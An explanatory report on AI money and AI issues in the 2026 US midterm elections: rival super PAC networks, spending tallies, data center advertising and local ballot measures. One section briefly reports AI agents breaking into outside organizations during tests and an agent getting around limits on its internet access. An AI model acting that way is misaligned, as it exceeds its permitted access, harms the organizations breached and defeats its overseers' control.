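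Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First wants developers of the most powerful models to be more transparent, supports limits on exports of advanced chips, and opposes pre-emption. Its structure resembles that of Leading the Future. A nonprofit, Public First Action, backs three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, works with both parties.

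Anthropic is the best-known donor, but its money did not pay for the super PACs' advertisements. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported that the company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July. Many news outlets assumed the first gift would fund campaign advertising until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had ruled this out for federal elections. In July, Anthropic said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, including at state and local level, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

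Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action may still have supported election spending indirectly. Tax rules do not let a nonprofit of this kind make campaigning for candidates its main activity, and lawyers usually take that to mean campaigning must be less than half of its spending. If Anthropic pays for public education, the group can legally spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Scripps News reported in September that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The other donors are mostly unknown. Transformer calculated in the spring, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, that anonymous donors had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million through the nonprofit. Anthropic employees also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's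 *Public First* tracker. The tracker shows the super PACs spending much more than they raised, so its list of donors must be incomplete.

Each network has accused the other's donors of self-interest. Anthropic's critics say the company wants regulation that would hold back its competitors, while Anthropic says its safety concerns are sincere. Leading the Future's donors would profit from lighter rules. Leading the Future also faces a legal complaint from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the center accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying through shell companies to conceal their spending.

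Smaller groups joined later. Shaunna Thomas founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports regulation, in June 2026, explicitly to counter groups like Leading the Future. Meta set aside $65 million for two super PACs of its own, but meant the money for state races. The Innovation Council, a nonprofit that defends President Trump's AI agenda, said it would spend up to $100 million, though Colorado Politics found in July that it had spent nothing on races yet.

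### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate banking committee. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties, and its advertisements rarely discussed cryptocurrency, focusing instead on issues that would move voters.

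The strategy works on politicians as much as on voters. If an industry spends $40 million against a critic who then loses, other politicians may decide the subject isn't worth the risk, and the industry never has to spend against them. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

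The two networks also share people. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, has done communications work for Fairshake. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025. The Intercept (2026) noted that the AI and crypto industries both split their operations into Republican and Democratic affiliates.

AI proved harder to defend than cryptocurrency. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), the main difference is that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas anger at AI was growing faster than many in both parties had expected. Fairshake also had no wealthy opponent from within its own industry. Brown, whose defeat had been Fairshake's most expensive victory, won a Senate seat again in November 2026.

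### The Alex Bores primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Jerry Nadler was giving up the seat, a safe Democratic one in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state law on catastrophic AI risk. Vlasto and his fellow strategist, Zac Moffatt, accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

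Few candidates for Congress had ever campaigned on AI as much as Bores did. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* listed his proposals, which included independent safety tests for the most powerful models and contingency plans with a possible "kill switch" in case AI development turned catastrophic. In April he added direct payments to make up for lost jobs, funded by taxes on AI. This was similar to Andrew Yang's proposal, which relied on a different tax.

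Think Big's first advertisement, in December, attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By February the attacks had moved to immigration. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. The narrator of one Think Big advertisement said, "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE" (NBC News, 2026, *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*). Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was a donor to Leading the Future.

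Jobs and Democracy answered with an advertisement saying that right-wing billionaires who "prop up ICE raids" were trying to buy the seat. It said that Bores had stood up to them before, but did not mention that the fight had been over AI.

The groups spent most of the money near the end of the campaign. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online log of federal filings, records that Think Big had spent $6.3 million and Jobs and Democracy $3.5 million by 5 June, less than three weeks before the vote. Jobs and Democracy then spent almost $10 million more.

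| Group or donor | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen, a crypto executive) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC (AI workers and others linked to AI safety) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

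A Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending for Bores at $15 million, about $2 million more than the filings show. By either figure, AI-funded groups spent much more for Bores than against him. Michael Bloomberg's contribution made total outside spending nearly even, with about $19 million for Bores and at least $18 million against him or for Lasher, his main rival.

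Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June, 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. Lasher was Nadler's protégé and had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, so he would have been the favorite even without any AI money.

Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, Transformer reported. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, but polls in May had him at most four points behind, and some had him ahead. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety rules, said the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

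The effect of that backlash is hard to separate from the gains an underdog ordinarily makes as he becomes better known. Jobs and Democracy's last $10 million cannot explain the close polls in May, because the group hadn't spent it yet. The money doesn't seem to have improved Bores's standing afterward either, since he lost by about the margin in the least favorable of those polls. But Think Big was also spending heavily in June, and the two efforts could have canceled each other out.

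Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data center construction. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Vlasto did not mention Bores's defeat in his statement after the result.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Advertising in the Bores race shifted from AI to immigration, and both networks' advertisements in other races also focused on subjects other than AI. In Texas, an American Mission advertisement called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. The group's first advertisement for him mentioned American technology investment but not AI. In Illinois, Think Big praised Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Public First's advertising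 for Valerie Foushee in North Carolina was about immigration raids and holding Trump to account, even though residents of her district were fighting over a proposed data center.

The advertisements had the same tone in June. ArcaMax quoted one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, in which Trump promised that she would "never let you down". Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Think Big had spent money to support, for standing up to drug companies.

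In February, however, Public First announced campaigns for two Republican senators on subjects close to its own concerns, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The one for Marsha Blackburn was to feature her work on children's online safety, and the one for Pete Ricketts his support for keeping AI chips away from China. Public First Action also asked New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and tell him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The advertisement did not ask anyone to vote for him, so tax rules might not treat it as campaigning. Nonprofits have good reason to talk about AI because they are supposed to educate the public about it, whereas a super PAC is only trying to win the race.

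Carson told NBC News that "we know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said voters cared about the cost of living and corruption, and that those concerns could not be separated from AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate about AI was still at an early stage. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency or the environment have also long advertised on other subjects, because their own issues are not every voter's first concern.

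When AI-funded groups run ads about other issues, politicians and voters can come away with very different impressions of the same campaign. A state legislator who reads that an AI group has spent $8 million against the sponsor of an AI law will understand that the law was the reason. A voter in Manhattan who sees an ad about ICE learns nothing about AI and may not know that AI investors paid for it, especially when the group running it is called Think Big or American Mission.

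It is less clear whether the money frightened legislators. Shortly after the attacks on Bores began, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act, and she negotiated changes before signing it. But companies had also been lobbying her on the bill, so the timing is weak evidence that the attacks influenced her. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign, and won a seat in the state senate on the day Bores lost.

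### How much the networks spent

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because the totals measure different things. The narrowest count covers independent expenditures, money a group reports spending for or against a particular federal candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total in Bloomberg's post-election report | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
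| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (to 22 October) |
| Part of this spent on primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million |
| General election spending by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figures from the filings are consistent. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries. Adding Public First's $23.3 million gives $50.7 million, which matches the total for both networks' primary spending in an analysis by The Intercept, as summarized by HR NEWS (2026).

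Bloomberg's totals are higher and probably include other kinds of spending. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, and federal candidate filings do not cover governors' races. It also promoted 16 Republican state legislators through Build American AI without disclosing how much it spent.

For Public First, the gap is about $40 million, and Bloomberg says the $63 million came from the group's own figures. Some of the difference may be grants to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047. Spending on public education would account for more of it. The gap is about the size of Anthropic's two gifts, though that could be a coincidence. If the $63 million includes that money, it overstates what Public First spent on electing candidates.

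Fundraising totals are higher. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the super PACs' filings show only about $81 million over the whole election cycle. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits affiliated with the industry, though much of that money never reached a federal race.

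By the standards of 2026, neither network was enormous. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit.

### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI, so the comparison is less damning for Public First than it looks. In May, Fox News reported that Leading the Future's latest Senate picks included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Trump had endorsed both, and both were front-runners in heavily Republican states.

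Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 winners out of 48, the same as Leading the Future's result, even if its money doesn't change any votes.

Public First also supported Hern, with about $800,000, so his race counts the same way in both groups' records. Leading the Future's win rate of 41 out of 48 excludes its largest effort, opposing Bores, because it supported no other candidate in that race. That effort accounted for more than a fifth of its federal spending.

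Fairshake supported the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024, also 85%. A few hard races explain why Fairshake was feared after that election while Leading the Future's reputation was damaged after 2026. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relayed reports by WIRED and TechCrunch. The losing candidates included Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, each backed by more than $500,000 from American Mission.

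Those losses don't show that the money was useless either, because Democrats won by wide margins across the country and a Republican in a close district would probably have struggled whichever group backed them. Public First's Republicans also did badly, while its Democrats did better. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had helped in his, in November, as one would expect in a Democratic year.

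In two contested races, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Flint and against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Both lost. The group also spent $300,000 supporting the candidate who beat Gomez. Two races are too few to tell whether its spending influenced the results or it chose opponents who were likely to lose anyway.

### The retreat from contested races and the loss in South Carolina

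Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to the analysis in HR NEWS, although Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash.

Leading the Future said primaries are a better use of money because candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. That is plausible, since the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat. The Intercept's reporter thought the industry had pulled back after seeing how the public felt about data centers and AI. Donors were also becoming nervous. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. These explanations are compatible, but Leading the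 Future's doesn't explain why the network then spent so heavily on a general election in South Carolina.

That contest was for the Senate seat of the late Lindsey Graham. Senator Darline Graham first had to win a Republican runoff in August (Cama, 2026, *Norman looks to flip the script against solar donors*). Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, so the seat at first looked like another safe choice. When it began to look vulnerable, American Mission and Building the Future ran ads in the final weeks. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

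Reports of what the two groups spent on her range from more than $2 million, which covers American Mission alone, to $5.2 million. Bloomberg gives more than $4.1 million for the network, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million. The $5.2 million figure comes from federal filings copied nearly three weeks after the election, so it probably includes late reports and is the best of the four. It is 14% of the network's total spending on federal candidates.

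Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result is weak evidence for this. Democrats also won statewide races in Texas that year, despite roughly $224 million from Musk for Republicans there, so South Carolina was part of a much larger swing. Showing that Graham's sponsors hurt her would require evidence that she did worse than similar Republicans without them.

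### What each side claimed

Public First declared victory. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and told Miller and colleagues that AI safety would be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator known for supporting state AI laws, both won House seats with Public First's help. Thomas, of Guardrails Alliance, said the story "could not be clearer" about the revolt against data centers and the political damage from siding with technology companies.

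Leading the Future claimed wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois early in the year, and Moffatt told Fox News that this success had allowed the group to expand. Its claims after November were more modest. Hunt said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that anyone serious about it should therefore build a broad coalition. The group said it would keep spending in 2028.

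Some of the winners the group backed may disagree with it on AI policy. Donalds supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". But the group does not need all of them to agree with it, because blocking or diluting a bill takes far fewer members of Congress than passing one. Public First's candidates will have to pass a bill to get the stricter federal rules they want.

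## What candidates said about AI in the autumn 2026 midterm campaign

The groups funded by the AI industry mostly kept AI out of their ads, but many candidates raised it by attacking data centers. Three days before the vote, Otterbein and Thompson reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026) that campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, nearly all of them hostile. Candidates said far less about catastrophic AI risk, even though AI systems had broken into several organizations' computers that year.

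### The summer's break-ins and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused more training in September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access.

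The heads of both companies and Elon Musk called for more government oversight. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" and called himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally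 binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

Some Democrats brought these events into the campaign. At a rally in mid-September, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who was also up for re-election, gave a speech that week calling for federal rules that require independent oversight and "prioritize safety above all else". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia responded to the accord by calling Trump unserious about the risks. Barack Obama urged Democrats to talk about AI and to have plans for safety and for protecting children, according to a Politico report. AMAC,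 a conservative group for older Americans, quoted that report in a hostile commentary, *How Democrats Are Exploiting Data Center Fears for Political Gain*.

Trump's replies were at least as useful to these Democrats as the break-ins, because voters could follow an argument about his response without knowing anything about AI agents. Ossoff talked about inspectors and treaties to show what a "capable president" would do, and in the same speech complained that Trump "calls us fools for worrying".

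By 2 October, over half of the Shapiro campaign's ad spending in 2026 had gone to ads that mentioned data centers, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026). A year earlier, Shapiro had declared Pennsylvania "all in on AI".

### How much advertising there was

The $173 million total comes from AdImpact, a firm that logs political ads. Democrats spent $140 million of it, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for an ad that made an openly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't find one.

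Data center ads made up about 1.5% of projected political ad spending, which AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) put at $11.6 billion. That total also covers the primaries. If half of it went to the general election, the share would be about 3%.

On the other hand, such a total may include the full cost of an ad that mentions the subject only in passing. One group spent $634,795 in August on an ad for David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin. The ad promised that he would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from "making your energy bills skyrocket".

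Spending on data center ads had been nearly even between the two parties until the end of the summer. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) used AdImpact's data on races for governor, House and Senate from January to August, and reported more than $22 million for Republican candidates and more than $21 million for Democrats. But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where most of the data center ads in the governor's race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones. His opponents cited data centers as evidence of alleged corruption, and he lost the Republican runoff in June. Without that race, Democrats would have been well ahead already.

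MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026), also using AdImpact's data, reported 15,000 television airings worth $7.6 million by early September, about a sixth of NPR's total for nearly the same period. NPR counted any ad that mentioned data centers, while MediaPost's figure probably covers fewer kinds of media or only ads mainly about the subject. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) described an analysis by Absecon Group, a political strategy firm, which found 717 campaigns running ads about data centers on Meta's and Google's platforms. Of these, 636 criticized data centers or wanted more regulation, and 10 defended them. Most spent less than $500.

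The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, looked for "tech accountability" messages in races for Congress and governor. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) found them in 136 races, including 86% of the Senate races rated toss-ups and every toss-up race for governor. A single ad was enough for a race to count, and the search terms included "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety". The result shows how widely the message had spread but not how prominent it was in any one race.

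| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MediaPost | Television airings to early September | $7.6 million |
| NPR | Ads in races for governor, House and Senate, January to August | More than $45 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson | General election ads to late October | $173 million |
| Greenwood | Ads on Meta's and Google's platforms to September | $3.26 million from 717 campaigns |
| Tech Oversight | "Tech accountability" ads, July to October | 136 races |

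An even larger figure, $187 million, covers something different, ads made *with* AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* attributes it to the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political ads. The group identified nearly 300 of these ads, mostly from Republicans. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign used AI to show his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Ads like this are in the same category as the deepfakes of 2024 and aren't about AI policy.

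Data centers also came up in debates, which AdImpact's totals don't cover. In a July debate among Democrats running for governor of Wisconsin, all four rivals of Francesca Hong, a socialist state legislator, promised to end tax incentives for data centers and to require union labor to build them, according to Semafor's *Progressives’ Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash*. Hong wanted to halt construction. At a separate forum where candidates answered with "yes" or "no" paddles, only Hong said "yes" to a pause. A respected poll had just given her a 22-point lead, but she lost the nomination to Crowley, who had returned to the race late with the outgoing governor's support.

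### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom the crypto industry helped defeat in 2024, was the Senate candidate most closely associated with the data center issue. He ran against Jon Husted, a Republican senator who had championed data centers when he was Ohio's lieutenant governor. Brown's campaign called Husted "the face of data centers". Ads from Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars".

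Ohio is in the PJM region, where data centers have pushed up the price of generating capacity, so the complaint had a real basis. The amount is harder to believe, because a typical American household's entire electricity bill is around $2,000 a year.

Husted responded in interviews but not in ads. He said he had always tried to hold the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, and he had introduced a bill to protect customers from higher rates. By late October, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, while Republicans had spent nothing. In an internal memo obtained by NPR, the Republican committee for Senate races called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and warned the technology industry that a Husted defeat would make politicians across the country wary of them.

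Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Amy Acton, a Democrat who proposed a conditional moratorium on data centers, won the governor's race the same day.

### Gina Hinojosa and James Talarico in Texas

Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state legislator, defeated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, after calling for an immediate moratorium on data centers. Texas has more planned data centers than any other state. In one ad, her campaign said Abbott took $20 million from data center executives and companies and "gave them billions in tax breaks", according to Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*.

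Abbott had already moved toward Hinojosa's position. In June he ordered an audit of technology companies' use of the power grid and promised to work with legislators to repeal the tax breaks. Her ad was well suited to an opponent who had changed his mind because it was about his donors and his record, which he could not change before November.

Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, took a milder position. He wanted to end state tax breaks for data centers and let communities decide whether to allow them, according to The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*. His final ads used a remark by Paxton, the state's attorney general, that Texas had plenty of room for data centers. Talarico won too. In central Texas, a commentator for the conservative site Hot Air saw more yard signs against data centers than for candidates (*The Two Trillion Dollar Question*, 2026). But only about $11 million of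 the country's data center advertising ran in Texas, less than half of what Democrats alone spent in Ohio.

### Jon Ossoff in Georgia

Ossoff went further on catastrophic AI risk than most candidates in competitive races. He discussed dangerous AI systems themselves in his rally speech in September and mentioned extinction in his victory speech on 3 November.

Ossoff's campaign was mostly about issues other than AI. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Senator Ossoff's victory fuels 2028 presidential speculation* (2026) described a campaign based on standing up to the Trump administration and reversing cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. An admiring profile, The Nation's *Jon Ossoff Showed Democrats How to Channel Voters’ Anger About Corruption*, quotes him at length, including from his victory speech, on insurance companies, rents and Trump's family business, but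 not on AI.

Ossoff beat Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, by 59% to 41%, according to The Nation. He had raised $126 million more than Collins, according to a Reuters figure in Hindustan Times' *Democrat Jon Ossoff takes dig at Trump after senate re-election* (2026). A candidate this far ahead risks little by raising an unfamiliar subject, and one who might run for president has a reason to. His victory shows that a strong candidate could talk about extinction and still win in a state Trump had carried, but not that the subject gained him votes.

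### Campaigns about AI rules in Colorado and Michigan

Manny Rutinel made AI rules central to his winning House campaign in Colorado's 8th congressional district. Miller and colleagues reported that he presented his support for state AI laws in the Colorado legislature as a main qualification. He campaigned on regulating AI itself, whereas Brown and Hinojosa campaigned mainly on where companies build data centers and who pays for the power. Colorado's best-known AI law addresses discrimination, so even Rutinel's campaign was mostly about everyday harms.

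Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, had a more detailed plan. She proposed requiring companies that automate jobs away to pay for retraining, and taxing business use of AI to support food aid and Medicaid. She also wanted outside experts or the government to review the most powerful models before release, which she told Transformer "starts to touch at some more of the existential questions". In Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, she said a Presbyterian minister in a heavily Republican county had asked her about AI as an existential threat.

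McMorrow lost the nomination to Abdul El-Sayed, who supported a moratorium on new data centers until federal protections were in place, and who won the seat in November. The two differed on much else, so the result doesn't prove that Michigan Democrats preferred a simple demand about data centers to a long plan about AI. Hong's defeat in Wisconsin suggests that supporting a moratorium doesn't guarantee success even in a Democratic primary.

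### Republicans who attacked data centers

Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, sounded much like the Democrats. His supporters spent over $2.5 million on an ad in which he promised to protect Floridians from "data centers that jack up utility rates and make everything else more expensive". He offered a "ratepayer protection plan". Donalds was one of the few prominent Republicans to win a contested race that year.

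A Republican operative told NPR that the party's most popular position was to allow data centers as long as they paid for their own energy. The operative spoke anonymously because the party was too divided to comment publicly. Trump said that communities rejecting data centers would become "backwards and poor", while Perry Johnson, who lost the Republican primary for governor of Michigan, wanted a moratorium.

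In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, called his opponent, David Crowley, "Data Center David". Both candidates wanted communities to have a say over data centers and the centers to pay for the electricity they used. Because their policies differed so little, they argued about which of them voters could trust, and each side pointed to the other's record.

### What the messages were about

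| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Power bills | Brown on Husted's record; Donalds's plan for ratepayers |
| Corporate power | Hinojosa on Abbott's donors; Democratic ads about tax breaks and AI super PACs |
| Jobs | McMorrow's retraining fund |
| Children | Online protections and phone-free schools, proposed by Annie Andrews in South Carolina |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Ossoff on inspectors, bioterrorism and a treaty |

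Candidates who talked about AI focused mainly on electricity bills and corporate power. Tech Oversight found that the most common ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates also campaigned on protecting children, the use of AI to deny health coverage, or AI's dangers in general. Tech Oversight treated these messages as newer and less common.

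Tech Oversight's list of themes does not include job loss, although it was the main AI issue in campaigns before 2023. Jobs came up more often as an argument for data centers, which Trump and other Republicans said would employ people.

Some claims about power bills went beyond the evidence. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centers for her state's rising bills. Alaska's power grid isn't connected to other states' grids, so data centers in the PJM grid region cannot raise prices in Alaska the way they do in Ohio.

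Catastrophic AI risk was a very small part of what candidates said. The clearest examples are a few speeches and McMorrow's plan, and a rally speech reaches far fewer people than a television ad shown for weeks. There may have been more ads about it than the published counts show, because Tech Oversight didn't list "artificial intelligence" among its search terms and AdImpact's totals cover data centers. Still, campaigns that wanted to frighten voters about AI had an extraordinary amount of news from the summer to use, and most of them focused on electricity instead. Catastrophic risk nevertheless got more attention than in the 2024 presidential race, when it hardly came up.

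Democrats also promised very different things under the same slogan. In an Atlantic article quoted by Hot Air, Rogé Karma argued that they had no plan to regulate AI and did not agree on what the problem was. Some wanted data centers to pay for power plants and grid upgrades, while others wanted local approval, an end to tax breaks or a full moratorium. Those who wanted a moratorium disagreed about how long it should last and what would end it. By December the party was turning to other dangers, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

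### The local votes on data centers

Dozens of towns, cities and counties voted directly on data centers. While results were still coming in, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted 41 measures and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45. A later count by the Ohio Capital Journal, cited in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, found 47 measures, of which data centers had lost 44 and won one, with two undecided. The later count is probably the best, since FOX 2 Detroit also reported 44 successful restrictions, based on a consultancy's research.

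Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Some outlets reported 21 votes there and others 18, apparently because Wilmington held four separate votes on zoning changes. Eleven of the Ohio measures were bans, which passed with about 73% support on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

Measures described as bans usually limited the size of data centers. Piqua prohibited those with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, while Urbana set its limit at 7.5. Elsewhere, voters approved moratoriums, caps on energy use or a requirement for public approval. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

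Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor. A year earlier, the commission had approved a $1 billion data center for Meta through an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings. City officials could not say whether the new limit affected the project, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). In Urbana, a developer had already sued over earlier restrictions and was offering the city $50 million to settle. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reported that data centers with permits or under construction looked likely to go ahead in most places.

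The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there decided against requiring the local government to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, which is fairly weak evidence that they support data centers.

Opponents of data centers took the results to show that the country agreed with them, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the results in calling for a national ban. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that many of the measures came from one state and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. It also argued that local people should make these decisions and be free to refuse data centers.

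Cato is right about the geography, and a further problem is that measures reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to organize. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group, worked with more than a dozen communities to draft the wording. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults across the state opposed data centers in their communities and 57% favored legal restrictions. Both figures are well below the 73% who voted for the bans. The gap is about what one would expect if the places that voted were more hostile to data centers than the rest of Ohio.

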